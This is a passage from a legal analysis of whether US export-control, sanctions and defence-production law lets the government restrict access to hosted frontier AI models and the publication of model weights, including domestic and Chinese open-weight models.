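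Legion then dropped its case, so no court ruled on whether the order was lawful. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, complained in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that every company building on American AI still faced the same threat. Kessler largely agreed, telling the House committee that developers now knew BIS had tools to limit a model's spread if they did not cooperate before release.

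### The is-informed letter

Lutnick issued the order as an "is-informed" letter. BIS had mostly used such letters to stop American firms from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, and it often followed them with a public rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says that is-informed letters are familiar but the breadth of this one is unprecedented.

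BIS can issue an is-informed letter quickly, partly because few people have to approve it. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Kessler testified that they need not sign off on a letter. BIS can therefore impose a licence requirement with less outside scrutiny than it faces when deciding whether to grant a licence.

The letter still needs a legal basis, and Lutnick cited two, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of ECRA on emerging technologies. The other is a section on foreign military intelligence in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the detailed rules that BIS issues under ECRA.

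### Whether Commerce must identify the technology first

The ECRA power is in section 4817 of title 50 of the U.S. Code. Subsection (a) requires the President to set up a process in which several agencies identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and that certain existing controls do not already cover. The agencies must consider how far the technology has developed abroad, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would stop it from spreading. The process must include public notice and comment. Subsection (b)(1) requires Commerce to control exports of technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)" and allows it to use interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required".

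The government can reasonably argue from this wording that Commerce may send an is-informed letter before the public comment period ends. Congress named the letter as an acceptable tool and called such controls "interim", which suggests that it expected Commerce to act before the ordinary process was over. If Commerce had to collect comments first, the power would be useless in an emergency. Although the process must include a comment period, the section does not state that the period must end before an interim control begins.

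But the word "identified" governs the whole of subsection (b)(1), including interim controls. Those controls are still useful on this reading, since they cover the months between identifying a technology and publishing a final rule on it. The law firm Akin Gump read the new Act in much the same way in *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018), which described a regular process in which agencies would identify technologies and then add them to the controls. ECRA's separate statement of policy supports both sides. It calls for regulating the release of critical technologies to foreigners whatever the underlying transaction, but it also puts identifying them first.

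Section 4817 is better read as requiring agencies to identify a technology before Commerce imposes an interim control on it, and Commerce probably skipped that step. Kessler testified that the June order went through no interagency review and that none was required. That may be true of is-informed letters in general, but section 4817 requires an interagency process for this power. Unless the agencies had already identified a category of technology that included Fable 5 and Mythos 5, there was no identified technology for Commerce's interim control to cover. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process and, if not, what allowed him to bypass it (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

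The government could fix this without new legislation. The agencies could identify a category now, for example models that score above a set level on tests of exploit writing. Commerce could then send letters quickly when a model in that category appeared. Mayer Brown similarly suggests that once BIS has settled the technical thresholds, it could publish them under 0Y521, a holding category on its control list.

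Even then, the June order fits poorly with the limits in section 4817. When Commerce chooses the level of control, it must consider which countries the United States already restricts, who would use the technology and for what, but the order treated Canadians and Russians alike. Commerce also can't use the section to control material protected by the Berman Amendment, IEEPA's exemption for informational materials.

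### Whether a military-intelligence rule can cover every foreigner

BIS created the other power in January 2021, in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls*. It is now section 744.22 of the EAR, which covers exports for military-intelligence purposes. Exporters need a licence if they know that an item is going to the military intelligence services of Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Venezuela or a few other countries. BIS can also tell a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" because of an unacceptable risk that the item will reach one of those services.

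The government's best argument rests on the word "diversion". An item can reach Russian military intelligence through a buyer in Toronto, and the section covers military intelligence services wherever they are. Hosted models are easy to divert because a spy needs only an account. Anthropic's own complaint about fraudulent accounts in February supports the point. Mayer Brown accepts that the public record offers some factual basis for finding an unacceptable risk, given what these models could reportedly do.

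That argument is too broad. If the chance of a fraudulent account justified a licence requirement for every foreigner, the list of countries and the word "specific" would have no effect. Nationality is also a poor measure of the risk, because a Russian officer can open an account with a stolen American identity as easily as with a stolen Canadian one, and the order as written let Americans keep their access. Harvard Law Review's essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick's letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

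BIS reviews licence applications under this section with a presumption of denial, which makes sense for a sale to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, but would also have applied to Legion's Canadian programmers. Lutnick's own exemption of 26 June also weakens the case for a limit on all foreigners, because it let foreign employees of the listed organisations use Mythos 5 whatever their nationality. He evidently thought an employer's vetting could deal with the risk of diversion.

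The section would support a narrower letter much better. BIS could require a licence for access by named customers, by resellers with a record of fraud, or by accounts it had linked to one of the listed countries. Such a letter might not have achieved much in June, because Anthropic already refused to sell in China, and the users who worried the government most were those Anthropic could not identify. But the difficulty of identifying a few users doesn't give BIS power over the rest.

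### Whether an answer is an export

Both powers apply only to exports and related transfers, so the order also depended on the claim that using a hosted model involves an export. BIS's *Export* (2016), section 734.13 of the EAR, defines the term to include an actual shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States. It also includes a deemed export, which is the release of "technology" or source code, "but not object code", to a foreign person inside the country.

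When one of Legion's programmers in Canada sends a prompt to Fable 5, a server in the United States computes the answer and sends it back. The weights stay on the server, so the programmer couldn't run Fable 5 on a computer in Toronto afterwards. If the controlled item is the model, it has not crossed the border.

The government can restrict access by a Canadian on a visa in San Francisco even if nothing crosses a border, but it has to show that Anthropic released technology or source code. "Technology" here means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, such as a blueprint. Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick's letter did not identify any controlled item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was the necessary information. The firm adds that the order may have been the first to treat a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

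"Release" also has a narrower meaning in export law than in ordinary use. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, a US national laboratory's guidance for its staff, explains that a company releases technology when a foreign person learns it, for instance by reading specifications or inspecting equipment in a way that reveals how it works. When BIS revised the rules in 2016, it stated that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that merely having potential access to technology is not one, because neither reveals the technology. A Fable 5 user sees the model's answers but never its weights, architecture or code.

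The exception for object code further weakens the government's position. Object code is the form of a program that a computer runs, as opposed to the source code that programmers write. A company can give a foreign engineer in California a complete working program in object code without making a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer could work out some of the source code from it. Someone who uses a hosted model gets much less, because they never receive the program.

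Anthropic's foreign engineers who work with the weights are in a different position. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest case for export controls, and *Harvard Law Review* agrees that giving someone access to them is probably a release of technology. But if a court decided that weights resembled object code more than a blueprint, showing them to a foreign engineer inside the United States would not be a deemed export either. Sending them abroad would still be an export, because the object-code exception covers only deemed exports.

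### What BIS told cloud companies

BIS had considered remote use in three advisory opinions before June 2026, each answering a company's questions about cloud computing. All three were still on its website when Lutnick sent his letter, and companies had relied on them widely.

In the first, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) considered companies that let customers run programs on their servers. It concluded that this service was outside the EAR because the provider did not send the customer any commodity, software or technology. Providers therefore did not need to ask about customers' nationality. BIS added that a provider that sent customers controlled software or instruction manuals would be exporting them, and that a provider that knew it was helping someone build missiles or chemical or biological weapons could still need a licence under a separate rule on services.

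The 2011 opinion answered a cloud company's question about whether it made a deemed export when its foreign administrators could see customers' controlled data. BIS reasoned from its 2009 opinion that the company was not the exporter of that data and so made no deemed export, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cloud Computing* (2013) explains. Lawyers warned at the time against reading too much into the two opinions. Nixon Peabody's *The Export Control Implications of Cloud Computing* (2011) noted that they covered few situations and left customers, not providers, responsible for complying.

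The third, *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), covers the case closest to a hosted model. A company had asked BIS about an online store where customers use an application on the seller's server without downloading it. BIS described a foreign user who sends data to an American server and receives the processed data back. It found no export of software, even when the software was restricted encryption software and the user was a foreign government. Fable 5 works in nearly the same way, since the user sends a prompt to a server and receives an answer.

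But BIS added that "there may be export of technology in this context", without explaining what it meant. National Law Review took the remark as a warning that a cloud service could need a licence for technology even if it sent no software to anyone.

The opinions do not bind a court, and BIS warned in 2009 that different facts might lead to a different answer. The provider in 2009 supplied only computing power to customers who brought their own programs and data, and it couldn't see what they ran. An AI developer supplies the knowledge in the model's answers. A government lawyer would argue that BIS had therefore never considered a service that could write an exploit on request. This important difference is a fair reason for BIS to reconsider its position, but Anthropic and its customers could not tell from the June letter whether BIS had done so, or why.

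### Answers as technology

The government's most promising reply is to treat the model's answers, rather than the model itself, as the export. If a user in Moscow gets instructions from a model for building a component that the EAR control, information needed to produce a controlled item has left the United States, whether it came from an engineer or a model. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that existing law plainly covers such answers.

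Tests by the Law Reform Institute give some evidence that the problem is real. The institute worked with an expert on the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the State Department's rules for military technology, to test models from four leading US developers. The testers asked plain questions about several categories of weapons, without trying to get around safeguards. Every model produced information that the rules would probably control in at least one category. The testers did not build anything to check the answers' accuracy, and they judged the answers against the military rules instead of the EAR, although both depend on what the information is for.

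Applying export law to a hosted model also requires deciding who the exporter is. In its 2009 opinion, BIS treated the customer as the main beneficiary of any data that came out of a cloud service, so the provider was not normally the exporter of that data. *Just Security* would hold the AI developer responsible, because the developer decides which users to admit and which safeguards to build. This is the more sensible rule for a hosted model, since the alternative makes nobody in the United States responsible for an answer to a user abroad. It is also harsh, because civil liability for export violations is strict, so a developer could be liable even if a user had tricked the model.

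The theory supports a much smaller order than the one Lutnick sent. Most answers contain nothing that the EAR control, even before applying the exclusion for published information. Whether an answer needs a licence also depends on where it goes, so the same technical explanation might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada and be forbidden for a Russian in Russia. Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole, including their use to summarise contracts. To defend that, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were so weak that only a complete ban could stop controlled information from getting out. Rozenshtein notes that this is exactly what the two sides disagreed about. Until the model writes an answer, the user also has only potential access to any controlled information in it, and BIS had decided in 2016 that potential access was not a release.

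### Distillation as transfer

The government could also argue that access amounts to a slow transfer of the model, because users can distill it. Anthropic would find this argument awkward to oppose because it cited distillation by Chinese developers when it argued for export controls.

*Harvard Law Review* responds by comparing a model's answers to object code. The rules don't treat handing over object code as a release of source code merely because someone might reconstruct the source. Copying much of a model's ability also takes a very large number of answers, and the result is a new model with its own weights. One answer to a Canadian programmer transfers almost none of Fable 5. If BIS knew that a particular customer was collecting answers by the million, it would have a better argument for calling the whole collection a transfer, and it could sensibly test that argument by requiring a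 licence for that customer.

The following table applies the rules, as BIS interpreted them before June 2026, to a few cases. Whether an export needs a licence depends on the item, the destination and the user.

| What happens | Is it an export? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A developer copies weights from Virginia to a server in Canada | Yes | The model leaves the United States |
| A Canadian engineer on a visa studies the weights in San Francisco | Probably | Deemed export of technology, unless weights count as object code |
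| A lawyer in Toronto has a hosted model summarise a contract | No | Neither the model nor any controlled technology leaves |
| A user abroad gets instructions needed to make a controlled item | Probably | The answer itself may be technology |
| A company abroad collects millions of answers to train a rival | Unclear | The company copies abilities without receiving the weights |

### The Remote Access Security Act

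The Remote Access Security Act would fill part of this gap by amending ECRA to let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to items under its control. The House passed the bill in January 2026, and it was still pending at the end of June, according to Mayer Brown.

Critics of the June order argue that the House would not have needed to pass the bill if BIS could already regulate remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as legislators' judgment that BIS needs more authority. On the day of the partial exemption, two other House members introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would help cloud companies report suspected misuse. Its sponsors complained that existing controls did not adequately cover chips that foreign customers rent remotely, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). This evidence is only moderately strong, and it carries less weight than BIS's own opinions.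 Courts are wary of using a bill that never became law to interpret an older statute, and legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency already has.

The Act would have settled whether Legion's use of Fable 5 was the kind of activity Commerce could license, but it would not have fixed the June order's other problems. BIS could have regulated remote access only to items that the EAR cover, so it would still have had to explain why the model, or its weights, was such an item. Section 4817 would still have required the agencies to identify the technology, and section 744.22 would still have been limited to military intelligence in a short list of countries. To restrict access for all foreigners, a drafter would need Congress to address those limits too.

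### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

A BIS rule on another kind of remote access took effect on 19 November. Chinese companies that can't buy advanced American AI chips had been renting them in data centres in third countries. BIS announced the rule, which is meant to close that route, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.

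According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company needs a licence to export advanced chips, or transfer them abroad, if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides computing above a set threshold to certain foreign-owned customers. The rule covers customers with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip power, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Linked data centres count together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading a customer's computing across several buildings. The rule also applies when an operator that bought chips for another purpose later starts serving these customers. Operators that already served them above the threshold have 90 days to get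 a licence.

This design avoids the main weakness of the June order. BIS attached the licence requirement to the chips, which are shipped abroad or transferred there, so it did not have to argue that renting computing power is an export. Remote use matters only as the buyer's purpose for the chips. BIS also defined the customers by their headquarters, which an operator can usually check, and set a threshold in advance. It published the rule for everyone and invited comments for 60 days, although it put the rule into force before receiving them.

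The same method would not have worked against Fable 5. When Anthropic answers a foreigner's prompt from a server in the United States, the chips and weights stay in the country, so there is no shipment for BIS to attach a condition to. The November rule did not extend export controls to such requests. It also formally removed 4E091, the category for model weights that the Biden administration had added to the control list in January 2025.

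## Restricting the publication of weights through export and import law

The June order was legally weak partly because Fable 5's weights never left Anthropic's control. Open-weight release seems more like an export than API access does, because it lets anyone abroad download the whole model. But BIS's rules exempt published information, so export law currently gives the government more power over weights that a developer keeps secret than over weights that it publishes.

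### How posting takes weights out of export control

Export controls apply to items that are "subject to the EAR", which include almost everything in the United States, though most items need no licence for most destinations. *Part 734* of the Bureau of Industry and Security's EAR sets this scope and excludes several kinds of information from it, including published technology and software.

eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* defines unclassified technology or software as published once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example by putting it in a public library, presenting it at an open conference or posting it on a public website. The section doesn't mention model weights, but weights released in these ways qualify whether they are technology or software.

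The wording of section 734.7 doesn't support requiring an export licence to post weights online. It lists internet posting as a way to publish and doesn't require permission first. A government lawyer could argue that the weights are still controlled when the developer posts them, but they are already public by the time a foreigner can download them. BIS also wrote exceptions that keep two kinds of file under control after posting, encryption software and instructions for making guns, and it has written none for weights.

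Under the condition about further dissemination, weights are not published and stay subject to the EAR if the developer approves each person who downloads them or forbids users to pass the files on. A licence that only forbids certain uses, such as building weapons, probably doesn't stop the weights from counting as published, because users can still share the files. The section doesn't require the owner's consent, so on its wording even weights posted by a thief might no longer be subject to the EAR.

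Some weights are outside the EAR even before anyone posts them. Section 734.8 excludes technology and software from fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. Fundamental research means work whose results scientists ordinarily share and on which the researchers have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. A university team has a good claim to this exclusion, while a company that usually keeps its models secret has a weaker one. If the company decides to keep a result proprietary, that result becomes subject to the EAR. Researchers who volunteer for a government review before publication keep the exclusion if they release the work consistently with that review.

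### What BIS would have to change

BIS created the publication exclusion by regulation and can narrow it the same way. Part 734 states that it describes how far BIS has used its legal authority, which leaves open how far that authority goes.

To require a licence before anyone posts weights, BIS would first need to add an exception to section 734.7. The 2020 gun exception is a useful template. Under it, a file that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a gun frame remains subject to the EAR even if someone posts it. BIS could write a similar paragraph for the weights of the most dangerous models. It would also have to put those weights on its control list with a licence requirement, because many items subject to the EAR don't need a licence.

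Two gaps would remain. A developer could claim that its weights came out of fundamental research, so section 734.8 would need the same exception. It could also argue that uploading files to a server in Virginia is not an export. BIS closed the second gap for controlled encryption software in section 734.17, which treats making the software available for download abroad as an export unless the person posting it takes adequate precautions against unauthorised transfers.

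The encryption rules also show how awkward it can be to control publication. The EAR do not cover a printed book of encryption source code, but they can cover the same code on a disk. After programmers sued in the 1990s, the government moved away from licensing published code. Source code that anyone can download is now outside the EAR if it meets conditions in section 742.15(b). Since 2021, most publishers have not had to file anything, but those using non-standard cryptography have had to email the government a copy of the code or its web address.

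A notice rule like this might suit weights better than a licence would. If a developer had to tell CAISI 30 days before posting them, the government could test the model and try to persuade the developer to wait. The government would still need another power to stop a developer who insisted on release.

BIS could make these changes quickly because ECRA lets it issue many rules without first seeking comments, as it did in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). But if it relied on section 4817, the emerging-technology power that Lutnick cited in June, it would have to follow that section's public process. Either way, developers would challenge the rule on free-speech grounds, and it would not affect models that foreign developers post from abroad unless BIS also extended it to foreign-made weights.

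### Control number 4E091

BIS once wrote a control for model weights as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, days before leaving office. The rule mostly concerned chips, but it also added an entry for weights, 4E091, to the Commerce Control List, where BIS gives each type of controlled item a number. The "E" stands for technology, so BIS treated weights as technology rather than software.

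4E091 covered closed (unpublished) weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. Exporting them anywhere required a licence. According to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025), BIS would normally refuse one if the recipient had its headquarters outside the United States and 18 allied and partner countries. Companies from those 18 countries could receive weights without a licence if they stored them securely. The control also applied to weights trained abroad on advanced chips made with American technology, including fine-tuned weights.

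Open weights were exempt however much computation had gone into them. Closed weights were also exempt if they were trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes this exemption as letting the threshold "float upwards". For example, if a Chinese developer had published a model trained with 4 × 10²⁶ operations, an American company's secret weights trained with 3 × 10²⁶ would no longer have been controlled. That is sensible if the two models are about equally capable, but training computation is only a rough measure of ability, and the American model might have been much better.

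BIS gave two reasons for not controlling open weights. First, the best open models were less advanced than the best closed ones, and nobody knew of an open model above the 10²⁶ threshold. Second, BIS judged that the economic and social benefits of publication outweighed the risks for the time being. The first reason is weaker now than in January 2025 because Moonshot's latest open weights are so capable.

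*The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the exemptions made the rule largely symbolic. The rule was largely symbolic as a limit on who could use dangerous models, since a developer could escape the control by publishing its weights. But BIS was mainly trying to stop rivals from obtaining secret American weights, and the exemptions did little to undermine that narrower aim because no company would give away its best model just to avoid a licence application.

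The rule never took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Kessler told BIS's enforcement staff not to enforce it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. But announcing a rescission doesn't repeal a regulation, and a year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the rule was still legally in effect. Its report, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), also found that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. BIS removed 4E091, the control on model weights, in November 2026, and no entry written specifically for weights has replaced it.

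### The holding category 0Y521

BIS can control a new item more quickly by placing it temporarily in the 0Y521 series while agencies decide whether to give it a permanent control number. The "Y" stands for a letter that shows the type of item, so software goes in 0D521 and technology in 0E521. In January 2020 BIS used the series for software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite images.

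BIS could control a new model's weights under 0E521 without issuing another rule as large as the AI Diffusion Rule. It could define the category by what a model can do, which would avoid the problems with counting training operations. A developer would then need a licence to move those weights to a data centre abroad or share them with a foreign partner, unless the weights had been published.

But the holding category would not stop the developer from posting the weights, because it applies only to items subject to the EAR, and published weights are not. To control an open-weight release, BIS would have to create the 0E521 entry and amend the publication exclusion at the same time. That combination is probably the shortest route to a licence requirement under existing export law, though it would still face the free-speech challenge.

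### What the government can still control after release

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still do some good after a developer has published weights, but only at the right "chokepoints". This is correct but limited, because none of those chokepoints is the model file. The benefit depends on how much the government can achieve by controlling what people need to use the file.

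Computing power is the most promising target for export controls. Chips are physical goods and remain subject to the EAR whatever model someone runs on them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule on rented chips, that it wanted to limit both the training and the running of advanced models. The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Chips going to American companies there are exempt if the companies meet reporting requirements.

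These limits curb large-scale use but do little about small-scale use. Compressed, Kimi K3.1 Pro can fit on 18 Nvidia H100 chips. A Chinese customer renting just under the November rule's threshold of about 760 such chips could run around 40 copies of the model, which is too few to serve a country but plenty for a hacking group.

The EAR also let the government restrict certain activities by Americans, wherever they are, that support weapons of mass destruction or foreign military intelligence. An American engineer might therefore need a licence to adapt a published model for Russian military intelligence, even though the Russians could download it without one. If a company fine-tunes an open model and keeps the result private, the new weights are subject to the EAR and BIS can restrict who receives them.

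BIS can also cut off named recipients, but only from items it controls, such as chips and unpublished software. A foreign company on its blacklist can still download published weights.

The gap between practical and legal control is widest for hosting. Ordering American cloud companies to drop a large open model would affect many users at once. But BIS's cloud opinions already weigh against treating hosted use as an export, and the model's weights aren't subject to the EAR at all. The government would need another statute to make cloud companies drop the model.

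### A laboratory that plans to post its weights

Suppose an American laboratory has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and plans to post the weights in January 2027. Before posting them, it sends a copy to a testing company in Brazil. The table compares the rules in force since 19 November 2026 with those that would apply if BIS had kept and enforced 4E091, assuming nobody had yet published a more advanced model.

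| Step | Current rules | With 4E091 in force |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory keeps the weights on a server in Virginia | Subject to the EAR, but no export | Same |
| It sends a private copy to the Brazilian testers | Export, probably without a licence | Licence needed, which BIS would normally refuse |
| It uploads the files to a private page on an American server | No export if no foreign person gets access | Same |
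| It makes the page public | Weights are published and leave the EAR | Same |
| Anyone abroad downloads them | No export licence needed | Same |

Before it publishes the weights, the laboratory probably needs no licence to send a private copy to Brazil, because no entry on the control list now covers them. The weights would fall into EAR99, the residual class for unlisted items that are subject to the EAR. The laboratory would still need a licence to send a private copy to an embargoed country, a blacklisted company or a foreign military intelligence service.

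Under 4E091, the laboratory could have published the weights more easily than it could have sent them to one Brazilian company for a safety test. That was an odd result, so a future rule should exempt secure sharing with testers.

Now suppose that, a week before the posting, BIS sends the laboratory an is-informed letter requiring a licence for any export of the weights. The weights are still subject to the EAR then, so a letter with a proper legal basis could stop the shipment to Brazil. It is doubtful that the letter could stop the posting, because section 734.7 has no exception for items named in a letter. The laboratory would have the better argument in court. But if it posted the weights and lost, it would risk criminal penalties, so it would probably wait, and BIS might get the delay it wanted without having to prove that it had the power to require it.

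If the laboratory has already made the page public, the letter comes too late to restrict the posted version. BIS would have to change the rules to control that version again, and people abroad would already have copies. BIS could still restrict later versions of the model that have not been published.

### The power to restrict Chinese models

American weights go abroad, but American companies also download weights from China, whose developers make most of the capable open models, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on this trend. They named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the adopters, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They called the trend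 a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years.

The best-fitting power is Executive Order 13873, which President Trump signed in 2019. It lets the Commerce Department block or set conditions on transactions in information technology from companies under the control or jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary" such as China. Commerce must find that the transaction poses an undue or unacceptable risk. The order covers installing and using technology as well as buying it, so a free download isn't automatically exempt. Commerce used this power in 2024 to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, and in January 2025 to restrict Chinese and Russian technology in internet-connected cars.

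A ban on Chinese weights would be harder to defend than either of those. The order draws its authority from IEEPA, which exempts informational materials, and a developer or user would argue that published weights are exempt. IEEPA also requires some foreign interest in the property. Moonshot has an obvious interest in a service it sells to Americans, but much less in a copy that one American company fine-tuned and gave to another, where it may hold only a copyright.

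Meyers (2026) argues in *Where the Weight Lies* that a government could implement a ban on hosted use of open-weight models, because cloud companies are few and easy to identify. Officials would struggle to detect a company running a Chinese model on its own servers, although large companies would probably obey a clear rule. The Commerce Department would have its strongest case for a ban limited to settings where a compromised model could do serious damage, such as the control systems of a power grid.

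The Entity List, which people often propose for the same purpose, is BIS's blacklist of foreign companies and organisations. Exporters need a licence to send them items subject to the EAR. Listing Moonshot could make it harder for the company to get American chips and software, but it would not prohibit American companies from downloading Moonshot's weights. BIS added Z.ai, then called Zhipu, to the list in January 2025. Z.ai has since published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and Hugging Face lawfully ran GLM-5.2 during its July investigation.

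A listing of Moonshot would also not automatically cover its subsidiaries currently. In September 2025 BIS extended the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed companies, but then suspended the change during trade talks with China. The suspension now runs until 10 January 2027.

### What has been adopted

The government considered several measures against Chinese AI companies and models in 2026, but it appears to have taken none of them by early December. In July, Uren wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) that it seemed certain the administration would add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List. BIS had added no one to the list in the first half of the year, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). In early September, Lawfare reported that officials were considering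 adding Moonshot to the list and issuing an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that sanctions were "on the table".

Existing restrictions mostly concern what governments themselves use. Texas, New York and Virginia barred DeepSeek from state devices in early 2025. A major worry was that DeepSeek's app sends users' data to China, which does not happen when someone runs the published weights on an isolated American server. Congress went further in the defence authorisation act for 2026, which requires the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek's models off its systems and bars contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

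| Measure | Who would have to change what they do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on DeepSeek on state devices | State employees | In force in several states |
| Pentagon ban on DeepSeek | Defense Department and its contractors | Law |
| Ban in all federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure | Federal contractors and infrastructure operators | Recommended by the two House chairs |
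| Entity List designation of Moonshot | Companies exporting to Moonshot | Reportedly considered |
| Liability for hosting Chinese models | American cloud companies | Reportedly considered |
| Treasury sanctions | Anyone dealing with the sanctioned developer | Publicly floated |
| General ban under Executive Order 13873 | American hosts and users | No order known |

A private American company can therefore still download Kimi K3.1 Pro, run it and sell products built on it, unless a contract or a rule for its industry forbids this. The government could most easily go further through procurement, because it can refuse to buy a product without showing that it has power over the product's other users. Extending the Pentagon's ban to other agencies would also affect many private companies, since contractors may not want to maintain separate models for federal work and other customers.

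## Other existing statutes a government might use

Export law cannot stop an American from using a hosted model, and BIS's rules exempt published weights. To restrict either without a new act of Congress, a government would have to rely on a statute written for another purpose, such as sanctions, wartime production, nuclear secrecy or consumer protection.

### Emergency sanctions

IEEPA, passed in 1977, is the basis for most US sanctions. The President must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The President can then block or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

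For a hosted model, IEEPA has one clear advantage over export controls because it covers services. BIS had to argue in June that answering a prompt was an export. Under IEEPA, the government could restrict the sale of access itself, wherever the weights are. The Treasury's Russia sanctions already cover some cloud-based services, according to the Harvard Law Review. The President could similarly forbid American companies from selling frontier-model access to anyone in Russia, or to a reseller that runs fraudulent accounts for Chinese developers.

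IEEPA is poorly suited to a broader restriction. The President may use it only to deal with the declared threat, so to ban access by Canadian programmers, the government would have to explain how their access contributes to that threat. IEEPA also gives no power over a purely domestic sale. When an American company uses an American model for its own work, there is usually no foreign interest to block.

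### The Berman Amendment and TikTok

The President can't use IEEPA, even against foreigners, to "directly or indirectly" regulate or prohibit the import or export of information or informational materials. This exemption is the Berman Amendment, which Congress passed in 1988 and broadened in 1994. It applies to any format, and the statute's examples include publications, films, compact discs and news feeds.

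Two federal judges applied it to an app in 2020. President Trump had used IEEPA that August against TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. The Commerce Department then prohibited American app stores from offering TikTok and American companies from hosting its traffic. The government argued that it was regulating business dealings between companies, not the videos.

In September Judge Carl Nichols in Washington blocked the app-store ban hours before it took effect. He found that TikTok's users were exchanging informational materials with people abroad and that the ban would at least indirectly stop them. He also found that the ban probably breached IEEPA's separate exemption for personal communications. In October Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Philadelphia blocked the restrictions due to begin in November, ruling for three people who made a living from TikTok videos. Nichols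 blocked those restrictions too in December, adding that Commerce had failed to consider obvious alternatives.

These were preliminary rulings by trial judges. No appeals court reviewed them, because President Biden revoked the order in 2021. The law Congress passed in 2024 to force a sale or ban of TikTok did not depend on IEEPA.

There is a good argument that the same exemption protects a model's answers. A contract summary or an essay is information in the ordinary sense, and cutting off access to the model indirectly stops the export of that information. Legion LegalTech made this argument in its June lawsuit, and *Harvard Law Review* considers it arguable. The government's best reply is that the Treasury reads the exemption as protecting only materials that already exist at the time of the transaction, whereas a model writes each answer on request. That reading is hard to reconcile with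 the TikTok rulings, which protected videos that users had not yet made when they installed the app.

Published weights would pass the Treasury's timing test, since the files are finished before anyone downloads them. But people don't read weights, and a court might decide they are closer to machinery than to a film on a disc. The exemption also leaves out some exports that the government controlled for national security under an older export statute. Congress replaced that statute in 2018, so a court would have to decide which exports the exemption now leaves out.

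IEEPA is therefore a risky basis for stopping an open-weight release. It is a safer basis for restricting named foreign customers who pay for access, although they could also raise the exemption.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to ensure the military could get what it needed. Under the act, the President can require a company to fill defence orders before its other orders, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. The act also forbids hoarding materials that the President has designated as scarce, and lets the government demand information from companies.

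The act's power to demand information is its most useful one for AI. President Biden relied on the act in October 2023, in Executive Order 14110, to make developers of the largest models report their training runs and safety tests. Critics called this a misuse of the act, but nobody challenged the order in court before President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A government could require reports again, for example on how many servers run a model and what its developer found in testing. Mark and Scher point out that compulsory reports would not restrict a model's release. The reports would help officials decide whether to seek a restriction under another law.

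A priority order could restrict access only as a side effect. If the Pentagon ordered so much use of a hosted model that its developer had no servers left for anyone else, the public would lose access. The order might be lawful if the Pentagon really needed the capacity. Mark and Scher consider whether the government could also tell cloud companies to favour customers it has vetted or to refuse the rest. They think this would require a broad reading of the act.

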